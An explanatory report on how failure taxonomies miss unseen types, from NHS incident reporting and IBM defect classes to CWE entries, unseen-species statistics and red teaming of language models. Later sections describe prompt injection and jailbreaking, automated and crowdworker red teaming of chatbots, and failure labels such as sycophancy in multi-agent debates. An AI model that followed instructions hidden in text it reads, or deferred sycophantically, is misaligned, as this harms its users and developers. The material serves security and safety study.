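Revising a national scheme can disrupt the statistics it is meant to produce. England's National Health Service (NHS) began to replace its old incident database in July 2021 and closed it on 30 June 2024. The new service can accept reports from anyone, including patients. It has a separate field for psychological harm, whereas the old database combined psychological and physical harm in a single grade. The new service kept the five grades for physical harm, but NHS England clarified their definitions, especially the boundaries between low, moderate and severe.

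NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* compares the average month when the old system was dominant, up to September 2023, with the average month after it closed.

| Physical harm | Old system, per month | New system, per month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
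| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

Total reports rose by about 13%, but fatal incidents more than doubled. NHS England thinks it unlikely that care became so much more dangerous. Under the old system, hospitals checked the harm grades before uploading their reports in batches, while the new system receives reports immediately. Staff may also have made more coding mistakes on an unfamiliar form, or stopped recording some minor incidents. The mix of reporting organisations has also changed.

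Because all this happened at once, nobody can say how much of the increase came from the clearer definitions. A real increase in deaths during those years would be just as hard to detect. Most organisations kept reporting to the old system for a while after joining the new one, which could have allowed a direct comparison if staff had graded the same incidents in both. A shared reference number would have made that comparison much easier, but the two databases are not linked, and NHS England has not yet established how many of the overlapping reports describe the same incidents.

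NHS England stopped publishing official statistics on incidents after October 2022 and resumed only in April 2025, under the label "official statistics in development". The reporting form now has a field for psychological harm, which addresses the gap that Hope and colleagues found. NHS England left these grades out of its comparison because it has little confidence in them while staff are still learning to use the field.

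The new service also accepts reports of risks, poor outcomes and good care, so that hospitals can learn from more than mistakes. Staff have rarely used these options. According to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)*, 96.96% of the 829,300 events recorded in those three months were ordinary incidents.

The United States also lost comparability between reports when its form changed, though on a smaller scale. AHRQ left 269,916 reports out of its 2023 analysis because they came from an earlier version of the form, whose content differed too much to combine with the rest. It also left out reports on the newest version, partly for the same reason. By 2026 it was publishing figures that combined the newest version with the one before, so the loss need not be permanent.

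### Using computers to sort the leftovers

Changing how analysts process old reports is less disruptive than changing the form. Frontline staff often choose "miscellaneous" because the official list is long and confusing. Researchers have trained programs to read those reports and suggest a specific category. Safety analysts who tried such a program on a dashboard found it helpful but disagreed about the confidence threshold for moving a report to another category. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* also pairs automatic sorting with human review.

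These programs can move a medication error that somebody filed as "miscellaneous" into the right category. But like the program that sorts Mozilla's bug reports, they can also move a failure that has no category of its own out of the catch-all and into the wrong category, so analysts have good reason to care about the confidence threshold.

A program can also search reports for a type of failure that the form has no category for. *Applying machine learning and natural language processing to patient safety event reports* (Tabaie, Tran and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study errors in diagnosing heart disease. The researchers had to know what they were looking for, but they did not need the reporters to have chosen the right label.

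To find failures that nobody specified in advance, analysts have to examine the catch-all category. AHRQ's *NPSD Data Spotlights* describes an AI analysis of the most common themes in the free text of the 57,234 "Other" reports from July 2024 to June 2025. American Data Network used a more traditional method, examining the events filed under "Other" and then adding 33 subcategories to its reporting software. These subcategories evidently needed their own catch-all, since the company's guide, *What is Patient Safety Event Reporting?*, has a section on events that staff wrongly file as "Other Other".

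### Jabin's argument that no list is enough

In 2024 Jabin recommended refining the lists for health software. In *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, Jabin (2026) still expects refinement to help but argues that it cannot remove the main limits, which come from classification itself. In his view, new categories "redistribute rather than eliminate" the problem, because an organisation that counts incidents has to turn each one into a separate unit with a standard label, and this discards some of the information that explains what happened.

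In his example, a doctor orders a drug through a hospital computer, and the system accepts the same order twice because of the screen's design and the way the doctor has to work. Somebody notices and corrects the mistake before the patient is harmed. Depending on the list of categories, this could be a medication error, a data-entry mistake, a workflow issue or a software design problem. Each label is partly right, but the duplicate order arose from a combination of the screen, the doctor and the working conditions.

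Jabin identifies four kinds of information that classification tends to lose. When an analyst assigns causes to separate categories, the record doesn't show how they interacted. It shows when somebody caught the duplicate, but not the design decisions and workarounds that led to it. If the same screen causes duplicates on many wards, the database lists them as unrelated events. And because a doctor's action is easier to see than a design flaw, "use error" becomes the usual explanation, and the hospital may retrain doctors instead of changing the screen.

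Suppose twenty wards with the same software each report one duplicate order, and staff divide the reports equally among Jabin's four labels. Each category gains five reports, which may be too few for anyone to notice, and a manager could not tell from the totals that a single fault caused all twenty. A fifth label, "duplicate order", would group the reports if staff used it, but it would not explain why the screen accepts the second order.

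The other hospital cases suggest that lists can recover more of this information than one might expect from Jabin's argument. The WHO classification lets an analyst give an incident several labels, so a duplicate order could count as both a medication problem and a device problem. AHRQ's diagnostic form records how long an error lasted and how many encounters it spanned, which preserves at least part of its history. In the Finnish study, where the list had detailed categories for software, the researchers attributed 169 of the 427 reports to interfaces or poor usability and only 23 to users' lack of competence. A bias towards blaming the user is therefore not inevitable, at least when specialists assign the labels.

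Jabin accepts that such changes improve matters but says they still leave something out. That is almost certainly true, but it is true of any summary, and it does not help an organisation decide whether its next revision would be worthwhile. His essay presents no new data and does not measure how much information the better lists lose. The Finnish researchers found that one missing category accounted for a fifth of their reports, so adding a single category can bring a large gain. Reporters' time is the stronger practical limit in these cases. The diagnostic form captures more of an event's history than a simple label does, but it has hardly spread beyond research.

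Jabin also argues that a language model that sorts narratives into categories discards information just as a person does. This applies to programs that only assign labels. An analyst who can go back from the label to the original narrative loses much less, if the reporter wrote down what happened. For the duplicate orders, the hospital would need the counts to discover that they keep happening and the narratives to work out what to change on the screen.

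## Software bug lists and the flaws they had no entry for

Programmers can classify failures more easily than nurses can, because a software fix usually shows what was wrong. IBM based a classification on this principle in the early 1990s. The main public list of security weaknesses covers far more products, but for years it had no adequate entry for a well-known family of processor flaws.

### Eight types of defect at IBM

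*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) described a scheme that several IBM projects had begun to use. The programmer who fixes a defect chooses one of eight types, based on what the fix changed, and notes whether something was missing or incorrect.

| Type | What the programmer had to correct |
|---|---|
| Function | A capability important enough to need a formal design change |
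| Interface | Communication with another component or a device driver |
| Checking | The validation of data before the program uses it |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as the starting value of a variable |
| Timing/serialization | The management of resources that several processes share |
| Build/package/merge | A mistake in a code library, change management or version control |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes |
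| Algorithm | A slow or incorrect procedure, without a design change |

Suppose an online shop adds each customer's purchases to the previous customer's total. The programmer finds that nothing resets the total to zero and adds a line that does. This is an assignment defect in which the assignment was missing.

By then the programmer has already fixed the bug. The label is for managers, who use the totals to judge how development is going. Function defects usually come from the design stage, so their share should fall as a product moves through coding and testing. If they are still common in the final tests, the product has probably reached testing too early, and another design review would help more than further tests. Chillarege and colleagues tried this on a component they already knew had gone wrong. In its last six months or so, the number of defects almost doubled, and function defects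 rose to nearly half of the total. The trial therefore shows that the figures can match a known problem, but not how often they would raise a false alarm.

The types must be mutually exclusive, which is roughly what "orthogonal" means here. If two types could reasonably fit the same correction, a change in the totals might reflect only a change in programmers' habits. The types must also be sufficient, meaning that together they cover every part of the process that managers want to judge. Otherwise one part could go badly wrong without affecting any total.

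Chillarege and colleagues admitted that they could not guarantee in advance that their list of defect types would be sufficient. They started with five types and reached eight by trying the scheme on more projects. The software in the first trial did not run several tasks at once, so the list did not need a type for timing defects. The list became inadequate when IBM applied it to software that ran tasks concurrently.

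Faults in programs that learn from examples fit the eight types badly. Suppose a spam filter blocks a hospital's appointment reminders because someone marked similar messages as spam in the examples it learned from. Engineers correct the examples and retrain the filter without changing any code. "Assignment" might be the nearest label, since some values were wrong, but it would lead managers to inspect the code, which had no mistake. The fault lay in how the company collected its examples, and none of the eight types would lead managers to check that. Clemson University's *Checklist* notes that other organisations have proposed extra categories for their own circumstances.

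An empty category can also be informative. IBM's scheme records each defect's trigger, the condition that brought it to light. When reviewers examined the design of a product that interacted heavily with other products, they reported no interface defects triggered by compatibility with those products. This gap was noticeable because the scheme had a category for that trigger, and it looked suspicious. The review team turned out to lack experience across products, so IBM held a second review.

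The scheme was also quick to use, taking a programmer from under a minute to four minutes per defect, which compares well with AHRQ's 15-page form for diagnostic errors.

### What automatic bug detectors miss

A static bug detector examines code without running it and looks for patterns that usually indicate a mistake. The patterns work like a category list, because the detector can report a bug only if someone has written a rule that covers it.

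Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, measured how much these rules leave out. They ran three detectors, Error Prone, Infer and SpotBugs, on 594 real bugs that programmers had already fixed in Java projects. A program picked out warnings on the lines that a fix had changed, as well as warnings that disappeared after the fix. Detectors issue so many warnings that some fall on a faulty line by coincidence, so Habib and Pradel then checked by hand whether each of the selected warnings described the actual bug. The three detectors together found 27 of the 594 bugs, or 4.5%.

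Some of the missed bugs resembled a pattern that a detector already looked for, so a broader rule could have caught them. Others were specific to the program's purpose and matched no existing pattern. For example, a payroll program that applies last year's tax rate may contain no suspicious code. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, report that several other studies also attribute most missed bugs to missing rules or to program-specific errors.

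More rules would help static analysis tools find more bugs. Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) describes a study in which Sahar Mehrpour and Thomas LaToza rewrote problems from manual code reviews as rules. They concluded that static analysis might be able to detect up to three quarters of all bugs. This is an estimate of what is possible, not what any detector does, and the rules came from problems that human reviewers had already noticed.

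Detectors do better on security flaws, although the pattern of misses is similar. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, tools for C missed between 47% and 80% of 192 real vulnerabilities and had particular trouble with flaws other than classic memory-handling mistakes. Combining tools cut the misses to between 30% and 69%, but also increased the share of flagged functions by 15 percentage points.

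Language models don't need a separate rule for each type of bug, but they still missed most of the bugs in one test. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025, using 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Coding agents, which are language models that can explore and run code, found fewer than 1% of these bugs when they had to audit a whole project at once. They did much better with a few files at a time, and the best run found 20.8%.

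The figures of 4.5% and 20.8% come from different bugs, programming languages and matching rules, so the gap between them does not measure progress. Recall, the share of the maintainers' bugs that a model found, also rose with stronger models and more reasoning effort. Developers have since released stronger models, so 20.8% is probably out of date.

The types of bugs the agents found may matter more than the number. At most 8.1% of a model's findings matched something the maintainers had fixed, but a panel of language models confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings as real bugs. A human grader who checked a sample without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings that neither considered inconclusive.

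Paina and colleagues sorted all the bugs into 33 types. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a kind of input the program should accept, made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the fixes. The researchers suggest that people tend to notice when a program visibly fails or doesn't match its description, while agents are better at spotting subtle logic errors.

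Agents therefore consistently miss certain kinds of bug, even without a fixed list. All ten models reported similar types of bug, so adding a second model would probably help less than adding a person who looks for different things. Similarly, a second radiologist who also searched only for nodules would often miss the same breast mass. A list of the bugs that maintainers have fixed would also be incomplete. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the valid bugs the agents reported unfixed for at least ten years.

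Tests of detection tools can also depend on a category list. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared tools on 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types. They tested five specialised detectors built on language models, each on one to four of those types. Two general coding agents covered all eight and had the highest recall. But the test included only those eight types, so the result cannot show how well the agents would find a flaw of an unlisted type.

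### Two entries that arrived late

Those eight types came from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the types of mistake that make software and hardware insecure. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs it with funding from the US government. In a companion list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), each flaw has its own number. When a security hole in one company's web server is added to CVE, an analyst then links it to the CWE entry for the type of mistake that caused it.

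On 3 January 2018, researchers and manufacturers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor flaws that could let a program read data it had no right to see. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, and the instructions it ran are called transient. They can still leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can use these traces to work out the data.

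MITRE's *CWE-1420* gives an example in code, in which a program checks that a requested position is within a list before reading from it. The attacker requests a position outside the list, where a secret is stored. The processor predicts that the check will succeed, reads the secret and uses it to select which part of a second list to load. When the check fails, the processor discards the secret, but that part of the second list stays in the cache. By timing how quickly each part loads, the attacker can find the one already cached and so deduce the secret.

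An entry for missing checks would not fit this flaw, because the program has a correct check. CWE-203, an older entry on observable discrepancies, covers the timing difference that reveals the secret, but not why the processor accessed the secret. CWE also covered only software weaknesses until 2020, when MITRE extended it to hardware.

The US National Vulnerability Database put Spectre and Meltdown under general entries for leaked information. These entries describe the consequence accurately, but they group a processor that guesses wrongly with a website that prints a password in an error message. MITRE added entries for parts of the problem, including one in 2018 on processor optimisations that undermine security checks and one in 2021 on data that transient execution leaves behind. It added a general entry for transient execution, with three narrower ones beneath it, on 29 February 2024,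 more than six years after Spectre and Meltdown were disclosed.

Most of that delay came before the formal proposal. Scott Constable of Intel submitted the general entry in September 2023, and specialists from AMD, Arm, Intel and two security companies contributed to it before MITRE published it about five months later.

Prompt injection took a similar course, but faster. An attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them instead of its developer's. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described an indirect form in which the instructions arrive through an outside source. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2024), a working group formed in 2024 to look for gaps in how CWE covered AI. In July, MITRE added an AI example to its existing entry for command injection. MITRE published a dedicated entry, *CWE-1427*, on 19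 November, again about five months after an outside company submitted it.

MITRE classes prompt injection as a kind of command injection. This was a reasonable starting point, since in both attacks a program treats an attacker's text as an instruction. Ordinary commands have a strict grammar, so a programmer can often stop command injection by neutralising the special characters that would begin a new command. A language model, however, receives its developer's instructions and the attacker's text in the same human language, with no particular character separating them.

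The new entry also left a gap. According to its notes for analysts, as of January 2026, indirect prompt injection (the form Greshake and colleagues had described) and jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its safety rules) might still need different entries.

### How CWE is revised

Anyone can propose a CWE entry through a public submission process. The finished entry for transient execution gives an idea of the evidence involved. It explains the mechanism, gives examples in code and in real products, and describes ways to detect the weakness. It lists possible defences, rates how well each one works, and cites research for many of these claims. It also has to be clear how the entry relates to existing ones, so that analysts know when to use it and when to choose a narrower one.

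Adding an entry takes specialists a lot of time. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) thanks 26 people for their work on a single new entry, about hardware designs that behave differently in simulation than in the finished circuit. An AI system helped with some of the drafting, and experts reviewed and edited the text. MITRE released the entry on 28 October 2026 as part of CWE 5.0, which contains 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new.

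Each CWE entry keeps its number when its wording changes, and MITRE records the date of each change. If MITRE withdraws an entry, it marks the entry as deprecated and does not reuse its number, so an old reference always points to the same weakness. MITRE can also keep an entry but discourage analysts from using it to label vulnerabilities. One rule in *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting failures of AI agents, cited an entry on managing privileges that MITRE now discourages. The suggested replacement explicitly mentions AI agents with more access than they need. The rule still worked, and the old citation still identified the idea behind it, but a later version of the rules should cite the replacement.

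Larger revisions are more disruptive. CWE 5.0 changed the data format in ways that could stop existing tools from reading it, so MITRE released version 4.21 on the same day for organisations that still use the old format. Version 4.21 includes the new content, although some of it appears only as notes. CWE's permanent numbers make the two versions much easier to compare than the two systems England's health service ran side by side, whose databases had no shared reference numbers.

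CWE 5.0 also lets MITRE record that two entries overlap. Overlap would have been a defect in IBM's scheme, because managers needed to count each bug once. But CWE has to describe hundreds of weaknesses for people with different purposes, and a strict rule against overlap would probably have excluded some useful entries.

The National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards agency NIST runs, has two catch-all labels. Analysts use "insufficient information" when a report says too little about the cause of a flaw, and "other" when the cause is clear but is not among the types the database uses. These two labels are more informative than the single "Other" on American hospital forms because they separate flaws that better reports would help classify from those that would need more categories. A flaw labeled "other" may still have a CWE entry, since the database uses only part of the CWE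 list.

Specific labels can be wrong too. In NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026), 25 of the 42 labels (59.5%) in a sample from the security firm VulnCheck matched NIST's choice. They often differed because a more specific entry existed. New entries would not prevent these labelling mistakes, or at least differences of judgement. A longer list may produce more of them, because analysts would have more entries to confuse.

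### Fixing one flaw and searching for its type

The missing entries arguably did little harm, since a flaw doesn't need a CWE entry to get a CVE number or a patch. Intel published guidance on defending against the processor flaws the day they were disclosed. Researchers also studied such flaws before CWE listed them. The references in CWE-1420 include a 2020 tool that searches software for Spectre-type flaws and a 2021 study that found new ones by working systematically through the events that make a processor discard its work. Although transient execution was missing from CWE for years, specialists had a name for it and knew what to look for.

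Listing a type of flaw doesn't guarantee that anybody will act on it, either. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, quotes Sachin Kode, head of security at ArmourCode, as saying that 41.5% of the vulnerabilities attackers are known to have exploited belong to types that experts already considered "unforgivable" two decades ago. Kode blames incentives, saying companies gain more from releasing products quickly than from removing familiar weaknesses.

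But a patch usually fixes only the flaw that somebody reported. Suppose a company has fifty products that pass customers' emails to a language model, and a researcher demonstrates prompt injection in one of them. The company can fix that product and close the report. To protect the other forty-nine, somebody has to recognise the flaw as an example of a type and check them for it too. *Robot Orthogonal Defect Classification*, which adapts IBM's approach to mobile robots, describes how developers sometimes fixed a defect quickly and forgot it, and how it returned because nobody had properly recorded its cause.

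A company can do this kind of search without a public category if it has an example of the error. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) presents BugStone, a system that starts from a single patched bug, uses a language model to work out the underlying error, and looks for the same error in the rest of the program. In a test on known security bugs, 92.2% of the matches it reported were correct.

A shared entry matters more when information has to pass between organisations. Toolmakers use CWE to describe which weaknesses their products can find, and MITRE uses it to rank the most important ones. MITRE's ranking of hardware weaknesses, *2025 CWE MIHW* (2025), includes two types of transient execution for the first time. Experts could not have voted for either type in the previous ranking, in 2021, because MITRE had not yet added them to CWE. MITRE's *2025 MIHW key insights* (2025) suggests that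 their inclusion may reflect greater concern about such flaws, but their absence in 2021 does not show that experts were less concerned then.

For Spectre and Meltdown, the objection is mostly right about patches but wrong about comparisons and priorities. Nobody has measured how many flaws went unfound because of the gap. The number may be small because these were among the most famous security flaws ever disclosed, but a less famous type of flaw would depend much more on the list.

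Adding an entry also doesn't relabel existing records. In August 2026, GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page that tracks use of the prompt-injection entry, listed only 19 vulnerabilities. Analysts can still file a prompt-injection flaw under command injection, or under its consequence, such as running an attacker's code. A developer who searched for prompt injection by its CWE number would miss those cases.

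## Estimating how many kinds of failure are still unseen

Specialists knew about transient execution for years before CWE listed it. We can't ask anyone about a failure that nobody has named, but statisticians can use the rare types in a sample to estimate how often new types will appear and the minimum number still missing. Ecologists use the same methods to estimate how many species their traps have not caught, and call this the unseen-species problem.

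The methods work for anything that comes in types. Efron and Thisted (1976) applied them to Shakespeare, whose works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which he used only once. A writer who used so many words only once probably knew many others that he never used. Efron and Thisted estimated that there were at least 35,000 of these unused words.

### Types seen once and types seen twice

Suppose annotators have labelled n failures, and f1 types of failure appear exactly once among them. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is f1/n.

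If you shuffle the n failures and turn them over one at a time, the last one will be of a new type only if no other failure shares its type, so it must be one of the f1 one-offs. The chance of that is f1/n. The next real failure has almost the same chance of being a new type, provided that it comes from the same source as the rest.

Alan Turing devised the estimate during the Second World War while breaking German Enigma codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953). Good explains that the obvious method, dividing a species' count by the sample size, works badly for rare species and gives a frequency of zero for any species not yet caught.

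A second formula estimates the number of unseen types. If f1 is the number of types seen exactly once and f2 the number seen exactly twice, at least about f1²/(2 × f2) types remain unseen. The statistician Anne Chao published an early version in 1984 and another in 1987, according to *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (2017).

The formula is easiest to derive if all the rare types are equally common, each appearing λ times in an average sample of this size. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events, the number of types seen once (f1) will be about λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice (f2) will be about λ/2 times f1. The second relation gives λ = 2 × f2/f1, and substituting this into the first gives f1²/(2 × f2) for the number never seen. In reality some rare types are much rarer than others, and these are the most likely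 to be missing from the sample, so the true number is usually higher and the formula gives a lower bound.

Suppose a company has labelled 2,000 chatbot failures, with six types seen once and three seen twice. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%, and at least about 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 types remain unseen. If the company's list has a category for every type seen so far, it covers about 99.7% of failures, even though about six or more categories are missing. These estimates don't measure severity, so the missing types could include the chatbot's most dangerous failure.

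With counts this small, both estimates are rough. Chance could easily have produced three or ten one-off types instead of six. If one of the three types seen twice had turned up a third time, the lower bound would have risen from six to nine. A labelling mistake can also look like a new type that appeared once. If two of the company's six one-off types were mistakes, the estimates would fall to 0.2% and about three types. Biologists have the same problem when DNA-sequencing errors look like rare microbes. *A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation* (Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden, 2018) discusses this problem, among others.

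No formula can give a matching upper bound. As *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* points out, there could always be a huge number of types too rare to appear in any sample of realistic size.

### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimates to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on millions of randomly altered inputs. When a fuzzer has found no bugs after a week, its user does not know whether the program is free of bugs or the fuzzer needs to run longer.

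In Böhme's main example, each input is like a trapped animal, and its species is defined by the path it takes through the program's code and whether the program crashes. Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on a library that decodes JPEG images.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken by exactly two inputs | 70 | 42 |
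| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths already found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The program never crashed, so a first crash would count as a new species. The chance that the next input causes a crash is therefore no higher than the chance that it reveals a new species. This holds only for inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors its detector can pick up.

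The estimated shares were less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The 12-hour figures, when AFL had found 4,944 paths, imply a total of about 6,400, and the 24-hour figures imply about 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of a week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low. After 24 hours, AFL had found at most about 95% of the paths, not the estimated 97.9%.

Böhme tested the method more systematically on six open-source programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each. For four programs, the estimated total number of paths came within 10% of the reference value in the first 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. The true totals were unknown, so the reference value was the same formula's estimate at 100 hours, and the earlier estimates were bound to converge on it whether or not it was right.

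A longer run on one of the slower programs, the XML parser libxml2, gives a better check. After six hours, AFL had found an average of 5,071 paths. Böhme's formula put this at 57.3% of the total, which implies about 8,900 paths. After 800 hours, AFL had found 10,846 and was still finding new ones late in the run. The estimate correctly showed that the search was far from finished after six hours, but it was too low by at least about 2,000 paths.

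Both formulas also depend on each type having a fixed chance of appearing, but AFL changes those chances as it runs. When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and varies it further, which makes neighbouring paths easier to find. Böhme expected this effect, called adaptive bias, to fade during a long run. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the standard estimators "systematically and substantially under-estimate the true risk" for fuzzers of this kind. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer. The researchers proposed new estimators that allow for the bias.

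Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, addressed another problem that arises when a single observation can belong to several types. In their example, the hundredth run of a program enters a part of the code that no earlier run has reached. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f1/n becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three such runs, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, tested by a non-adaptive fuzzer, this cut the median error to about a fifth. The same correction would suit any scheme that lets annotators give one failure several labels.

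Estimation is still difficult for adaptive fuzzers. When Lee and Böhme tested an earlier correction for adaptive bias, its estimates were at least 100 times too low for every program. Their own correction typically gave estimates about 30 times too high, which is a safer error than underestimating.

### Saturation in 3,211 failed debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tests for saturation in failures of AI systems. The researchers collected 3,211 runs in which several language models debated a problem for more than one round and still got it wrong. In 1,913 of these, for example, the models settled on an answer before checking it properly. The finished taxonomy has 6 parent categories, 11 child categories and 26 fine-grained labels, and a run can have several labels.

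The researchers then drew smaller random samples from the same runs, ten of each size, and counted how many of the 26 labels appeared.

| Failed runs in the sample | Fine-grained labels recovered |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 (all) | 100% |

Fifty runs were enough to recover every parent and child category. This suggests that a similar study could find the broad kinds of failure with a small sample but would need hundreds or thousands of runs to find the rare ones.

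But it is circular to use the curve as evidence that the list is complete. The researchers built the 26 labels from the same 3,211 runs, so the curve had to reach 100%. Any type of failure they missed or included under a neighbouring label would be absent from both the labels recovered and the total. A taxonomy with three very broad labels would have produced a curve that flattened even sooner.

Most of the curve can be predicted from how often each label occurs. Only one run was labeled "sycophancy", which means deferring to others instead of judging for oneself, and only five were labeled for dogmatically refusing to revise an answer. A random sample of 500 runs has about an 84% chance of missing the first label and a 43% chance of missing the second. These two labels are enough to explain the 4.6% of labels missing at that sample size.

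The Good-Turing estimate looks even more reassuring. Exactly one label was seen once, so the estimated chance that the next failed run shows a new type is 1/3,211, or about 0.03%. Chao's formula would divide by zero because no label was seen twice, so statisticians use f1 × (f1 − 1)/2 instead, where f1 is the number of labels seen once. This gives a lower bound of zero unseen types.

These figures mean little because the researchers had removed much of the evidence they depend on. Both formulas use the number of failure types that appeared only once, but the researchers had instructed the language model that merged the draft categories into a final list not to keep "tiny one-off labels". That was a sensible way to get a usable taxonomy, but an estimate of what a list leaves out should use counts taken before the categories are merged.

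The test in which annotators described 200 failed runs without seeing the taxonomy gives a more believable figure. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted a fine-grained label and 98.1% fitted a parent category. The 6.6% that fitted no fine-grained label is about 200 times the Good-Turing figure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a share of errors and the second is a probability per run. Some descriptions may also have been too vague to match any label. Even so, the gap is far too large to support the view that the list was practically complete.

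All of this applies only to the kinds of debate in the sample. The researchers expect other failures in systems whose models work through shared files, tools or long-term memory.

### Updates, adversaries and menus

A model update can make the Good-Turing estimate fall just as a new problem appears. Suppose the company with 2,000 labelled failures updates its chatbot, and 5% of the new version's failures are of a type that the old version never produced. Among the next 100 failures, five are of this type and the other 95 are of types that were already common. Because the new type has appeared five times, it does not count as a one-off. The number of one-off types stays at six while the total rises to 2,100, so the estimate falls from 0.30% to 0.29%. Yet immediately after the update, the true chance that a failure would be of a new type was at least 5%. The company could restart the count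 with each version, but it would then have only 100 failures instead of 2,100. A change in who uses the chatbot, or what they use it for, would cause the same problem, with no update to show when the change happened.

Adversaries break the assumption of independent sampling because they choose inputs to make the system fail. A failure that almost never happens in ordinary use could become common within a day if somebody publishes instructions for triggering it. The 0.3% would still apply to ordinary users' failures, but not to the attackers'.

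Red teams can also distort the estimate. If a team repeats every successful trick until it has worked three times, no type in its records will have appeared only once, so the estimate will be zero however many new tricks the team keeps finding. If the team never uses the same trick twice, every type will be a one-off and the estimate will be 100%. Both figures result from how the team works and don't indicate how many weaknesses remain. Failures found by red teams therefore need to be counted separately from those in a random sample of ordinary use, and the Good-Turing formula suits only the random sample.

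The hardest assumption to meet is that annotators recognise a new type when they see one. In Böhme's experiments, software gave each path its own identifier, so a new path could not be misfiled under an old one. But an annotator with a fixed menu and no free-text field has no way to record a new type. If the company's annotators had used such a menu, they might have filed the six one-off failures under common labels. Both estimates would then have been zero, the best possible result, even though new types had appeared.

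Adding "other" to the menu does not solve this. In the American hospital database, a formula that treated "Other" as a type would count it as one extremely common type, although the label covers many different problems. Analysts would first have to read those reports and sort them into types, including types with only one report. The same applies to a chatbot's failures. If annotators describe each failure in their own words before they see the menu, analysts can count the one-off types from the descriptions, although the count will depend on how finely they split them.

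## Red teaming language models with and without a list of harms

A red team's findings depend on which prompts it chooses and which replies it counts as failures, and a list of harms can restrict either. Researchers have tried approaches ranging from an open invitation to make a chatbot misbehave to a list of more than 2,000 harmful topics.

### Searching for one harm at a time

The first red teams for language models wrote their prompts by hand. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the work in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) judged whether each answer was offensive. The question-writing model saw no examples of successful attacks, yet 18,444 of its half a million questions (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

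This search found offensive replies that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases Perez and colleagues identified as most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 never appeared in an existing set of conversations that paid human attackers had written.

However, the classifier could recognise only one kind of failure, offensive language. Perez and colleagues later searched the chatbot's replies to the same half a million questions for any 13 consecutive words copied from its training data. They found 1,709 such replies, and in 821 of them the copied words occurred only once in the training set. This suggests a privacy risk, because the chatbot could repeat something that a single person had posted online. A report on offensive language alone would not have revealed this problem. Perez and colleagues warned that outsiders might discover a class of harm that a company's red team had not expected,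 since a classifier built for hate speech will not detect misinformation.

Training the question-writer to raise the classifier's score made the search more successful but narrower, because the model kept repeating a line of questioning that worked. In one version, over 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

### An open brief for 324 crowdworkers

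Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, took almost the opposite approach at Anthropic. They asked 324 US crowdworkers to talk to a chatbot and "make the AI behave badly", and deliberately did not define harm. The workers saw a short list of example topics but could choose their own. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end of each conversation they rated their success from 0 to 4. They produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from about 50 people.

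The researchers later labeled a random sample of 1,000 attacks. Three reviewers read each conversation and could give it up to two of 20 topic tags. The researchers had drawn these tags from published taxonomies, content moderators' guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics. But reviewers used "Other" often enough for Ganguli and colleagues to conclude that a fixed set of tags was unlikely to be comprehensive.

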